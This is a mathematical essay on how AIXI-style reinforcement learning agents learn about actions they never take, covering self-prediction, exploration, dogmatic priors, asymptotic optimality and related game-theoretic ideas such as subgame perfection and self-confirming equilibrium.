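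If the agent evaluated every action using the correct environment and its own true policy, it would be locally optimal after every history, and therefore optimal. Wyeth expected an agent that was nearly certain about itself to be nearly optimal. He also liked that such an agent could still learn to expect interference with its actions.

He argued that this trust could last. In a deterministic environment, percepts never count against the true hypothesis. The agent's own actions can count against it only when the agent breaks ties at random, because its policy then gives the chosen action a probability below 1. If one action is always strictly best and discounting is geometric, the theorem would imply that the agent stays nearly optimal for ever.

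Wyeth later added a note that the theorem is broken. The gap is in a lemma meant to show that the agent does not badly underestimate its options. At each later step, the proof replaces the value of what the agent will do with the highest action-value available. This works only if the agent recognises the best action. Its estimates for actions that its policy avoids can be too low, so it may pass over the best action, and it will then also underestimate the earlier actions that lead to that choice.

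The original sink or swim example shows how such an underestimate can arise. Suppose the agent's true policy stays on the island but would swim if it were in the water. The agent gives this policy probability 0.99 and gives the remaining 0.01 to a policy that jumps in and sinks. Self-reflective AIXI evaluates jumping by predicting what would happen after it saw itself jump. Its true policy never jumps, so seeing a jump would rule out that policy and leave only the one that sinks. The agent therefore values jumping at 0 and stays on the island.

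This agent is 99 per cent sure of the truth about itself and still loses 0.5. It would lose just as much if it were 99.9999 per cent sure, because $\mu^{\pi_S}$ gives probability zero to every history in which the agent jumps. The inequality therefore does not limit what the agent believes would follow a jump. Wyeth thinks specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair the proof, but he doubts the theorem is true as stated, and the example is a good reason to doubt it.

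Some randomness in the agent's policy would change the calculation. Suppose the agent takes a random action one time in ten, so that with two actions available it takes the one it doesn't favour 5 per cent of the time. A jump no longer rules out its true policy, because it might have been a random action. After seeing itself jump, the agent would give its true policy probability

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01} \approx 0.83.$$

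With that policy it would swim 95 per cent of the time, so jumping is worth about 0.79. This is more than 0.5, so the agent would now prefer to jump.

### Exploration and chained gaps

Kim and Lee use random exploration to remove the off-policy condition. Their version of Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q^\zeta_\xi$ with probability $1-\tau$ and a random action otherwise. Their proof also needs a different way of bounding the agent's shortfall.

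Let $\pi$ be the exploring agent's policy, and let

$$\delta_1(h) = \max_a Q^\pi_\mu(h,a) - V^\pi_\mu(h)$$

be its one-step gap, the most it could gain by changing its current action alone. The shortfall $V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h)$ is this gap plus the difference between the highest $Q^*_\mu$ and the highest $Q^\pi_\mu$. That difference is no larger than the largest difference between $Q^*_\mu$ and $Q^\pi_\mu$ for any single action. Call this action $a'$. Its two action-values differ only because of what the agent does later, so

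$$V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \leq \delta_1(h) + \gamma\sum_e \mu(e \mid ha')\big[V^*_\mu(ha'e) - V^\pi_\mu(ha'e)\big].$$

Catt and colleagues reached a similar inequality and used their condition to compare the gap after the worst action with the gap on the agent's own path. Kim and Lee instead apply the inequality again to the gap on the right. After $L$ rounds,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \leq \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}'\big[\delta_1(h_{<t+l})\big],$$

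where $\mathbb{E}'$ averages over the histories that result from taking $a'$ at each step. Like the identity on the optimal path, this bound adds up one-step gaps on a path that the agent might never choose. But the path has only $L$ steps, and with a large enough $L$ the remainder $\gamma^L$ is as small as we like.

The agent needs accurate predictions on this path, and exploration ensures that it gets them. Every action has probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, so any sequence of $l+1$ actions has probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^{l+1}$. A prediction that is badly wrong after such a sequence must therefore also be noticeably wrong on average over the agent's own possible futures. As the agent learns, this average error falls below any positive number $\beta$. The expected error in its action-values after $l$ steps on the path is then below

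$$2\beta\left(\frac{\tau}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)^{-(l+1)}.$$

Since $L$ is fixed, $\beta$ eventually becomes small enough for all these errors to be negligible.

In the version of sink or swim that goes on forever, the exploring agent doesn't need to know beforehand that it would swim, because a random action will eventually put it in the water, and it will then probably swim across.

The agent still loses some value by acting at random. Kim and Lee prove the steps specific to Self-AIXI and say that the rest repeats their earlier proof almost word for word. Working through the full argument gives an eventual shortfall of at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the exploration rate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 0.02 for an exploration rate of 0.001 and 0.2 for a rate of 0.01.

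They give the full proof for AIQI, their agent without an environment model. AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted reward for the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. It can't calculate this return until the $H$ rewards have arrived, so each of its predictors uses past returns from only one step in every $N$. Because $N$ is chosen to be larger than $H$, the proof can apply these predictors to imagined continuations of the history, as the chained bound requires.

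With suitable settings, the theorem limits AIQI's eventual shortfall to any chosen margin $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the settings $\tau = 0.001$, $M = 1{,}000$, $H = 66$ and $N = 104$ are enough. The chain then has 39 steps, and with two actions, a particular sequence of 39 actions may have a probability as low as $2 \times 10^{-129}$. This bound guarantees nothing until the average prediction error is even smaller than that, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long the agent takes to become nearly optimal.

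Both results require a grain of truth. For Self-AIXI, the environment class must contain the true environment, and $\mathcal{P}$ must contain the exploring agent's own policy. For AIQI, the class of predictors must contain the true distribution of its own returns, which depends on the predictions it makes. A reflective oracle can provide suitable classes if the agent may break ties at random. The theorem also applies only to agents that generate their own experience.

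The guarantee also compares the agent's value only with the best value still achievable from its current history. After drowning, that value is 0, so a drowned agent counts as optimal. An agent with two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1 sinks by accident on 5 per cent of its strokes, so it completes a ten-stroke swim only about 60 per cent of the time. If exploration continues forever and a fatal action remains available, the agent will eventually take it. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee for Self-AIXI, noting an earlier result that agents that satisfy stronger forms of asymptotic optimality die with certainty.

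### Planning a few steps ahead

A designer can also make the agent rely less on predictions of itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that, like self-reflective AIXI, use one mixture $\rho$ to predict both actions and percepts. Their $k$-step planner assumes that it will choose its next $k$ actions well, and predicts its own behaviour only after that. It picks the action with the highest value of

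$$Q^k_\rho(h,a) = \sum_e \rho(e \mid ha)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_\rho(hae,a')\Big],$$

where $Q^1_\rho$ is the ordinary action-value based on the agent's predictions of itself. In the ten-stroke swim, the jump is the first action. The table shows how much the agent must trust itself to make jumping worth more than staying.

| Actions planned | Strokes left to self-prediction | Trust needed at each stroke |
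|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 93.3% |
| 4 | 7 | 90.6% |
| 8 | 3 | 79.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | 0 | none |

Meulemans and colleagues explain why even a planner that looks only $k$ steps ahead might come to act like one that looks ahead without limit. As it learns to predict its own $k$-step plans, it can plan $k$ steps and rely on those predictions for what follows, which has the effect of planning $2k$ steps. When it has learned to predict that behaviour too, it looks even further ahead. But a planner that stays on the shore gets no evidence about how it would behave in the water, so its predictions of that behaviour need not improve.

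Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorem for $k$-step planners therefore still assumes a version of the off-policy condition. They say that nobody has proved the condition for any specific class of models, and report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which weight hypotheses by simplicity as AIXI does. That failure counts against Catt and colleagues' conjecture that only exotic classes violate the condition, although the mixtures Meulemans and colleagues study predict actions and percepts together.

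Meulemans and colleagues can drop the condition if $k$ grows without limit. The agent then eventually plans beyond the end of any swim of fixed length, so it does not need to trust its later strokes. But the agent also assumes that it will control more and more of its future actions. In the radioactive room, a planner that looked ahead as far as lifting the drum would make the same mistake as direct AIXI.

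## What experience can teach about actions never taken

An agent that stays on the shore also gets no evidence about the water, or about anything else that depends on an action it avoids. But an agent can, under a certain condition, learn to predict almost perfectly what happens on the path it does follow.

### Merging of opinions

The condition is a grain of truth: the agent's mixture $\xi$ must give the true environment $\mu$ some positive weight $w_\mu$, however small. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), and Kim and Lee apply it to agents like AIXI. If policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$, then with probability 1

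$$\sup_E\big|\xi^\pi(E \mid h_{<t}) - \mu^\pi(E \mid h_{<t})\big| \to 0.$$

Here $E$ can be any event, including one about the agent's whole infinite future. The expression on the left is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the agent's probability for an event and the true one.

To see why the two must merge, consider the ratio

$$z_t = \frac{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\mu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

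Each new percept $e$ multiplies $z_t$ by $\xi(e \mid ha)/\mu(e \mid ha)$. Since $e$ occurs with probability $\mu(e \mid ha)$, the average multiplier is at most $\sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)$, which is at most 1. The ratio $z_t$ therefore never rises on average, and it can't fall below $w_\mu$. Such a quantity converges to a finite limit with probability 1. As it converges, the multipliers approach 1, so $\xi$ and $\mu$ give nearly the same probabilities to what happens next.

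The agent's current weight on the truth is $w_\mu/z_t$, so it doesn't fade to zero. The chance that $z_t$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. An agent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on the truth therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reducing it to 0.0001.

All these probabilities concern histories that $\pi$ produces. Suppose an agent goes right or left each day. Going right gives a reward of 1 on some days and 0 on the others. The agent thinks the chance of a 1 is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5, and it is actually 0.7. Going left gives the same reward every day. The agent assigns probability 0.95 to that reward being 0.1 and only 0.05 to it being 0.9, which is the true value.

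After 100 days on the right with 70 rewards, the evidence favours a 0.7 chance of reward there over a 0.5 chance by about 3,700 to 1. The probability that the left has a 0.9 chance of reward is still 0.05, and it will stay at 0.05 even after a million days on the right, because both hypotheses about the left make the same predictions about the right.

Planning ahead does not necessarily solve this. Let $V$ be the agent's current estimate of the reward for going right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left once and then keeping to the better side is worth

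$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times (0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9V).$$

This is 0.653 when $V = 0.7$ and 0.482 when $V = 0.5$, so the agent prefers to keep going right for every $V$ in that range. It loses 0.2 a day forever. Its reasoning contains no error, and if its beliefs are well calibrated, 19 out of 20 such agents are right not to try the left. A more patient agent would try it, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $V = 0.7$, one visit to the left is worth about 0.704.

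Rare actions fall between these extremes. One of Kim and Lee's lemmas implies that if the total variation distance is $D$ and the agent takes an action with probability $p$, then its predictions after that action are off by at most $2D/p$. With $D = 0.001$, this bound is about 0.002 when $p = 0.95$ and 0.04 when $p = 0.05$. When $p = 0.001$, the bound is 2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

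### A prior that makes every deviation look fatal

The agent that avoided the left had only a pessimistic guess about it. Leike and Hutter showed that what they call the dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour, even though the prior gives positive weight to every computable environment.

Their construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, a computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. It adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 for ever, a condition they call hell. The new mixture is

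$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

(The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.) While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict every percept equally well, so no percept changes their relative weights. The agent keeps giving $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ a probability of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

Following $\pi$ after a history $h$ is worth at least $V^\pi_\xi(h)$. A deviation earns nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 if it is false, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. If $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is above $\varepsilon$, the agent's only optimal action is therefore the one $\pi$ prescribes. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any deviation leads to hell, and it stays with $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above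 0.01 from it.

Leike and Hutter describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, the agent follows it and averages one third per bit, although random guessing would average one half. On a row of slot machines, the agent could stay forever at any machine that pays something on average. In the prediction task, an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't get stuck following $\pi$, because permanent punishment doesn't affect its choices.

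The dogmatic agent meets every standard considered so far. Its prior contains a grain of truth, and its predictions about its own future merge with the truth. It is also off-policy optimal by its own beliefs if it follows AIXI's planning formula after every history.

Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic prior unnatural, but ruling it out is difficult. AIXI's prior depends on program lengths, which depend on the programming language, so choosing a dogmatic prior amounts to choosing an unusual language. Translating ordinary programs into that language adds only about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, or seven bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. One could require that translation in the other direction be short too, but judging what counts as short requires a reference language, and choosing that language raises the same problem.

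The agent would lose this belief if a fault made it deviate once and it then received any reward. The environment $\nu$ gives probability zero to reward after a deviation, so the agent would rule out $\nu$ and go back to the beliefs in $\xi$. A prior that delayed hell until a hundred steps after the deviation would be harder to refute, since the agent would probably return to $\pi$'s instructions, or stop caring about its future, long before the hundred steps were over.

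### Five dollars or ten

More data would not help in the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows the rules and its own program. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

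Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing." If the agent finds a proof of $S$, its program makes it take the five. It then gets five dollars, so the first half of $S$ is true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an if-sentence is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten. So if the agent can prove $S$, then $S$ is true.

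The agent can make this argument itself. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of $S$ and takes the five.

The agent has proved $S$, which is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Its mistake is to use $S$ to predict what would happen if it did. After taking the five, the agent sees nothing that contradicts $S$.

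The dogmatic agent could in principle learn from a single accident, and random actions would disrupt this proof too. Suppose a coin the agent cannot predict sometimes makes it take the ten. The agent can no longer infer that it will not take the ten, so the step that made the second half of $S$ true fails. When it does take the ten, it gets ten dollars and $S$ is false.

### When the agent also has to predict its actions

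Without a grain of truth, an agent may fail to learn even about actions it takes all the time. This can happen to joint AIXI because its hypotheses, unlike AIXI's, gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

The difference matters even in a trivial environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. Compare two hypotheses:

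- The actions are coin flips, and each reward copies the action before it.
- The actions follow a certain pattern, and the rewards are coin flips.

Suppose the actions happen to follow the pattern for 20 steps. The first hypothesis predicts every reward but gives the actions a probability of $2^{-20}$, while the second predicts every action but gives the rewards a probability of $2^{-20}$. They tie, even though the second is useless for predicting rewards. A learner that scored them only on the rewards would favour the first by about a million to one.

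Usually a third hypothesis, which includes both the pattern and the copying rule, would beat the other two. Such a hypothesis exists if some program generates the actions, but AIXI-like choices are harder to compute than anything in the mixture, so there may be no third hypothesis for them. Wyeth and Hutter derive joint AIXI's failure to learn the copying rule from a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) about predicting selected bits of a sequence. No program can compute the harmful action sequences, and on them the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Under AIXI's mixture, that probability stays above some positive number, because the mixture includes the copying rule, which always predicts the rewards correctly.

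Normalisation, which rescales the probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1, removes this failure in deterministic computable environments, provided the percepts never stop. Without it, the probabilities can add up to less than 1 because the universal distribution allows for the sequence ending. If the distribution gives 0.3 to a 0, 0.5 to a 1 and the remaining 0.2 to stopping, normalisation divides the first two by 0.8, which gives 0.375 and 0.625. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

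Joint AIXI might never choose a harmful sequence itself, and nobody has shown whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The positive result covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't rule out false beliefs about what would follow other actions.

### What exploration buys

An agent can get evidence about actions it considers inferior by sometimes taking them. In the daily choice between right and left, an agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 goes left about once in 20 days. The first time it does, it learns that left gives a reward of 0.9, and it prefers left from then on. It still goes right on 5 per cent of days, which lowers its average reward by 0.01 a day, so the net gain from exploration is 0.19 a day.

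If the left gave only 0.1, the same habit would lose the agent 0.03 a day and find nothing better. An agent that gives the good outcome a probability of 0.05 therefore expects to lose about 0.02 a day in the long run by exploring. Given its beliefs, the agent is right not to explore this way, so the designer has to impose exploration as a safeguard in case those beliefs are wrong.

Reaching a better outcome may also take several steps. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the action it doesn't favour with probability 0.05. If each step of a deviation requires that action, the agent completes a deviation of n steps with probability 0.05^n.

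| Steps in the deviation | Probability | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 5 | about 3 in 10 million | 3.2 million |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 10 trillion |

An agent that could attempt the five-step deviation once a day would need almost 9,000 years on average.

Grouping the random actions makes long deviations much more common. Suppose the agent still spends a tenth of its time acting at random, but in blocks of five steps. A block then begins every 50 steps on average, and a particular sequence of five actions occurs in one block out of 32, so the agent completes the deviation about once every 1,600 steps rather than once every 3.2 million. However, a block also takes the agent much further from the behaviour it considers best, which matters if some of the places it can reach are dangerous.

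### Limits on learning to act optimally

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) summarises his proof as showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that the same failure affects every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior in this class of environments.

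They then asked whether any other agent could do better, and distinguished two standards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over time goes to zero in every environment of the class. The weaker standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

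If the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy meets the stronger standard in all computable environments. Suppose "up" always gives 0.5, "down" always gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that is about to choose down three times in a row has a shortfall of at least 0.13. If its shortfall goes to zero, then after some step $T$ it never again chooses down three times in a row.

Now change the environment so that, after step $T$, the agent gets a reward of 1 for its third consecutive down and for every down after that. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the change. It earns at most 0.5, while a policy that always chose down would get two rewards of 0 and then 1 forever, which is worth 0.81. Lattimore and Hutter prove that for any computable discount function, requiring a suitable number of downs makes the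 shortfall at least one quarter.

Because they act at random, Kim and Lee's exploring agents avoid this trap with only a small shortfall. With an exploration rate of 0.1, an agent in the first environment chooses down 5 per cent of the time, so its shortfall is always 0.025. A deterministic agent can run the same experiments on a schedule, but its shortfall jumps to at least 0.13 just before three scheduled downs. The random agent's shortfall never jumps like this, because even the agent can't predict when the next experiment will come.

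No computable deterministic policy can meet even the weaker standard in all computable environments, because one of these environments runs the agent's own program and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the program's output. The policy earns nothing there, although it could have earned 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter note that this argument does not rule out a program that uses random numbers. They also construct an incomputable policy that meets the weaker standard when discounting is geometric. It resembles AIXI with added exploration. The agent explores often enough, and for long enough at a time, to test its model, but rarely enough to still benefit from what it knows.

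For some discount functions, no policy, even an incomputable one, can meet the weaker standard. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, then at any step $t$, half of the remaining weight falls on steps from $2t$ onwards, so the agent becomes more patient as it ages. At step 1,000, rewards that begin only after another thousand steps of work still matter to it, and it may have to run an experiment as long as its life so far to find out whether they exist. Repeating such experiments takes up a substantial fraction of its life, but it may miss a large reward if it stops.

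### Exploration that cannot be undone

Like the drowned swimmer, an agent that has led itself into an inescapable hell counts as optimal by both standards. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem may be unavoidable for learners in environments where some mistakes are irreversible.

The policy BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, meets the weaker standard by adding periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its average shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment. But according to Leike and Hutter, it must sometimes take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

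Exploring less and less often doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose an untried action is either fatal or hugely beneficial, and the agent tries it at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, starting at step 2. The chance that it has still not tried the action after step $T$ is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{t}\Big) = \frac{1}{T},$$

which goes to zero. The agent is therefore certain to find the benefit, if there is one, and certain to die if there isn't. If the probability is $1/t^2$ instead, the product tends to one half. Half of all such agents never try the action. They survive if it is fatal, but they miss the benefit if it is good. An agent that cannot tell the two cases apart in advance has the same chance of discovery as of death.

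Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied this conflict in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). Their result is the source of Catt and colleagues' remark that agents with the stronger forms of asymptotic optimality die with certainty. If every mistake can be undone, exploration only loses the agent some reward. But an agent that is guaranteed to discover every hidden benefit has to keep taking risks that a cautious person would refuse, even when some mistakes are permanent.

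### Learning from someone else's actions

An agent might avoid these risks if another player has already taken them. It could study a record of that player's actions and percepts and then take over. If its policy is self-optimizing for a given class of environments, then in every environment of that class its shortfall at the moment it takes over shrinks to zero as the record grows, even though it gets no trial period of its own.

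Whether this is possible depends on what the earlier player did. If that player always went right in the daily choice between right and left, no policy is self-optimizing for the environments in that example. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a new agent that starts by going right loses at least 0.02 if the left gives 0.9, and one that starts by going left loses at least 0.06 if the left gives 0.1. Neither loss shrinks as the record grows, though a single visit to the left by the earlier player would have shown which reward the left gives.

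Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is self-optimizing whenever any policy is rests on two inequalities. Let $\pi_\xi$ be the policy that is optimal for the mixture, let $\tilde\pi$ be a self-optimizing one, and let $w_t(\nu)$ be the weight of environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. With all values taken at that history,

$$w_t(\mu)\big[V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big] \leq \sum_\nu w_t(\nu)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big] \leq \sum_\nu w_t(\nu)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big].$$

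The first inequality holds because the sum adds terms that are never negative. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest average value over the mixture. The last sum goes to zero because $\tilde\pi$ is self-optimizing. The weight $w_t(\mu)$ on the true environment does not go to zero, by the same argument about $z_t$ that explains merging, so the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ must go to zero.

The second inequality requires $\pi_\xi$ to be optimal for the mixture after a history that another player produced. AIXI satisfies this if it follows its planning formula after every history, but the theorem does not cover a version that is optimal only from the start. Off-policy optimality is useful here because it lets an agent take over from another player and benefit from that player's experience.

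The theorem doesn't help AIXI with a dogmatic prior, because it requires a self-optimizing policy and none exists for the class of all computable environments. It applies to narrower classes, and Hutter's main example is ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the latest observation contains everything relevant and some policy visits every state infinitely often, so there is no inescapable hell.

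The agent must also become more patient over time. Suppose the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$. At step 1,000, a hundred steps of experiments use up about 9 per cent of the remaining weight. At step 1,000,000, they use up only 0.01 per cent, so the agent loses little by experimenting to learn whatever the record lacks. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, the next hundred steps always have more than 99.99 per cent of the remaining weight. Hutter's condition on discounting therefore excludes geometric discounting.

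These weights are almost the same as $1/(k(k+1))$, for which Lattimore and Hutter proved that even weak asymptotic optimality is impossible. Patience helps in the ergodic case because the agent can reach and test every state in a limited time. In the class of all computable environments, a reward can require an unbroken run of actions as long as the agent's growing horizon, so a more patient agent only has longer experiments to consider.

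To prove that AIQI, their agent without an environment model, can lack this property where AIXI has it, Kim and Lee use a task that repeats in short episodes. In its two-step version, an episode gives a reward only at the end:

| First action | Second action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | anything else | 0 |
| anything else | anything | 0.3 |

The best policy always chooses A. The earlier player chooses the first action at random and, after starting with A, chooses A again only 15 per cent of the time. From the record, AIQI learns that episodes starting with A end with an average reward of 0.15, while the others end with 0.3. When it takes over, it therefore starts with another action unless it explores. Kim and Lee prove that the resulting shortfall remains however long the record is, and they extend the example to episodes of any greater length.

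If AIQI ever reached the second step after choosing A, it would correctly choose A again, because in the record A after A gives 1. It avoids the first A only because it predicts returns as if the earlier player will make the second choice. AIXI predicts percepts rather than returns, so it can combine the first A with a better second action than the earlier player usually took.

Kim and Lee's example is the easiest case for AIXI, which has nothing to learn because the class contains only the true environment. But an agent that began unsure of the rules could learn them from the record, because the earlier player repeatedly tries every combination of actions.

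## When others respond to what the agent would do

In the examples so far, the agent's environment reacts only to actions the agent has taken. Competitors, customers and forecasters may also react to actions they expect it to take. When they do, the agent's reward can depend on what it would do in situations it never reaches.

### An untested threat

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has a monopoly. If the firm enters, the incumbent can either share the market or start a price war.

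| Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | has nothing to decide | 0 | 2 |
| enters | accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| enters | fights | −1 | −1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, each firm's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In one equilibrium of this game, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates it. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight, so the incumbent never has to carry out its threat. Neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy, since entering would lower the entrant's payoff from 0 to −1 and the incumbent already gets 2, the most it can get.

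If we hold the entrant's strategy fixed at staying out, the incumbent gets 2 whether it would fight or accommodate. This is the outcome-equivalence argument again, and it explains why Nash equilibrium permits the threat to fight. But van Damme (1990), in *Signaling and Forward Induction in a Market Entry Context*, points out that in a game the players themselves determine which events have probability zero. If the entrant does come in, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it does better to accommodate.

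Selten's 1965 requirement of subgame perfection rules out the threat. A subgame is everything that can follow from a point where the player about to move knows exactly what has happened. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The subgame after entry contains only the incumbent's decision, so the incumbent must accommodate, and an entrant that foresees this will enter. For a single agent in a fixed environment, this requirement is equivalent to off-policy optimality.

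Selten later observed in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that a game's normal form, the table of payoffs for every combination of strategies, doesn't show which equilibria are subgame perfect. The table doesn't show that the incumbent sees the entry before it decides, so it could be the same for a game in which the two firms chose "enter or stay out" and "fight or accommodate" at the same moment.

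Selten shared the 1994 economics prize partly for this idea. Mäler explained in *Award ceremony speech* that it excludes empty promises as well as empty threats. Van Damme reports that game theorists agree almost unanimously that equilibria which fail the test make no sense. But he adds that Binmore and others had found logical difficulties in backward induction, which assumes rational play even after a move that no rational player would have made.

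### The case for commitment

An incumbent gets 2 if entrants know it would fight and 1 if it would accommodate them, so it may do better by being disposed to fight.

*Credibility and Reputation* presents much the same game and imagines the threatened player baring her teeth and growling that she will fight, whatever the consequences. The growl doesn't change any payoffs, so the challenger can ignore it. A contract might work better. Suppose the incumbent signs an agreement to pay a penalty of 3 if it ever accommodates the entrant. Accommodating is then worth −2, which is worse than fighting, so the threat to fight is subgame perfect in the new game. The entrant stays out, and the incumbent never has to pay the penalty.

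Supporters of subgame perfection accept that commitment is valuable, but they want signing the contract to be a move in the game. Supporters of commitment reply that some agents need no contract, because the incumbent's policy is enough to deter an entrant that can read the incumbent's program or has good evidence of how it behaves.

Whether a policy of fighting is better than accommodating then depends on how many entrants recognise it. If it deters a fraction $d$ of them and the rest enter, it is worth $2d - (1-d) = 3d - 1$. That exceeds the 1 from accommodating only if $d$ is above two thirds. The entrant may also commit. In van Damme's own entry game, the second firm to move threatens to enter whatever the first one does. If an entrant committed to entering meets an incumbent committed to fighting, both get −1.

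A series of entrants seems to give the incumbent another reason to fight. Suppose it has branches in 20 towns and faces a new entrant in each, one after another. It earns 20 if it accommodates them all and 40 if they all stay out. Fighting one entrant costs it 2, but it gains 1 for each later entrant this deters, so a price war seems worthwhile if it deters at least three. But in the last town no entrants are left to deter, so the incumbent accommodates. A price war in the town before can't change that, so the incumbent accommodates there too, and so on back to the first town. Selten called this the chain-store paradox.

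Robert Rosenthal argued in 1980 that players in such games should reason like a single decision-maker. At each move, they should assign a probability to every later choice and use backward induction to find the best action given those probabilities. An incumbent that thinks later entrants would probably be scared off can then be right to fight. Like Self-AIXI, the incumbent relies on predictions of later behaviour, and those predictions may be wrong.

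Threats are harder to judge when players have private information. In another of van Damme's examples, firm 1 can enter a market, and firm 2 can then enter too and start a battle. Firm 1 is very probably the stronger firm, but only firm 1 knows whether it is. In one equilibrium, firm 1 stays out even if it is strong, because firm 2 would take its entry as a sign of weakness and attack. The threat is credible in the sense that a firm with this belief would want to attack, and the belief is never tested because firm 1 never enters. Van Damme concludes that deciding which threats are credible here requires deciding which beliefs are credible.

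One proposed answer is that firm 2 should attribute an unexpected entry to whichever type of firm 1 would most readily risk it. Suppose an unopposed entry earns 1 and a weak firm loses 1 in a battle. If a strong firm would lose only 0.5, it has more reason to take the risk than a weak one, so firm 2 should believe that it faces a strong firm and stay away, and the threat is no longer credible. If a strong firm would instead lose 2 even when it won the battle, the weak firm has more reason to take the risk, and the threat remains credible.

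### Beliefs that stay wrong

An entrant may also fear a price war that the incumbent does not intend to start. It then stays out and never discovers its mistake, like a single agent with a false belief about an action it avoids. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) studied such situations in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play but may be wrong about what would happen off it.

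If the entrant stays out and the incumbent would accommodate entry, their strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would gain by entering. Both players act exactly as they do in the Nash equilibrium with the threat, so an observer couldn't tell the two equilibria apart even after watching the market for years.

In other games, false beliefs produce behaviour that occurs in no Nash equilibrium. Suppose an incumbent serves an eastern and a western town, and a different firm is considering entering each. The incumbent can defend only one town, and must choose which when it knows that at least one firm is entering but not where. A firm gets 2 if it enters an undefended town, −1 if it enters a defended one, and 0 if it stays out. Each firm is certain that the incumbent would defend the town that firm is considering. Both therefore stay out,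 and neither sees evidence against its belief.

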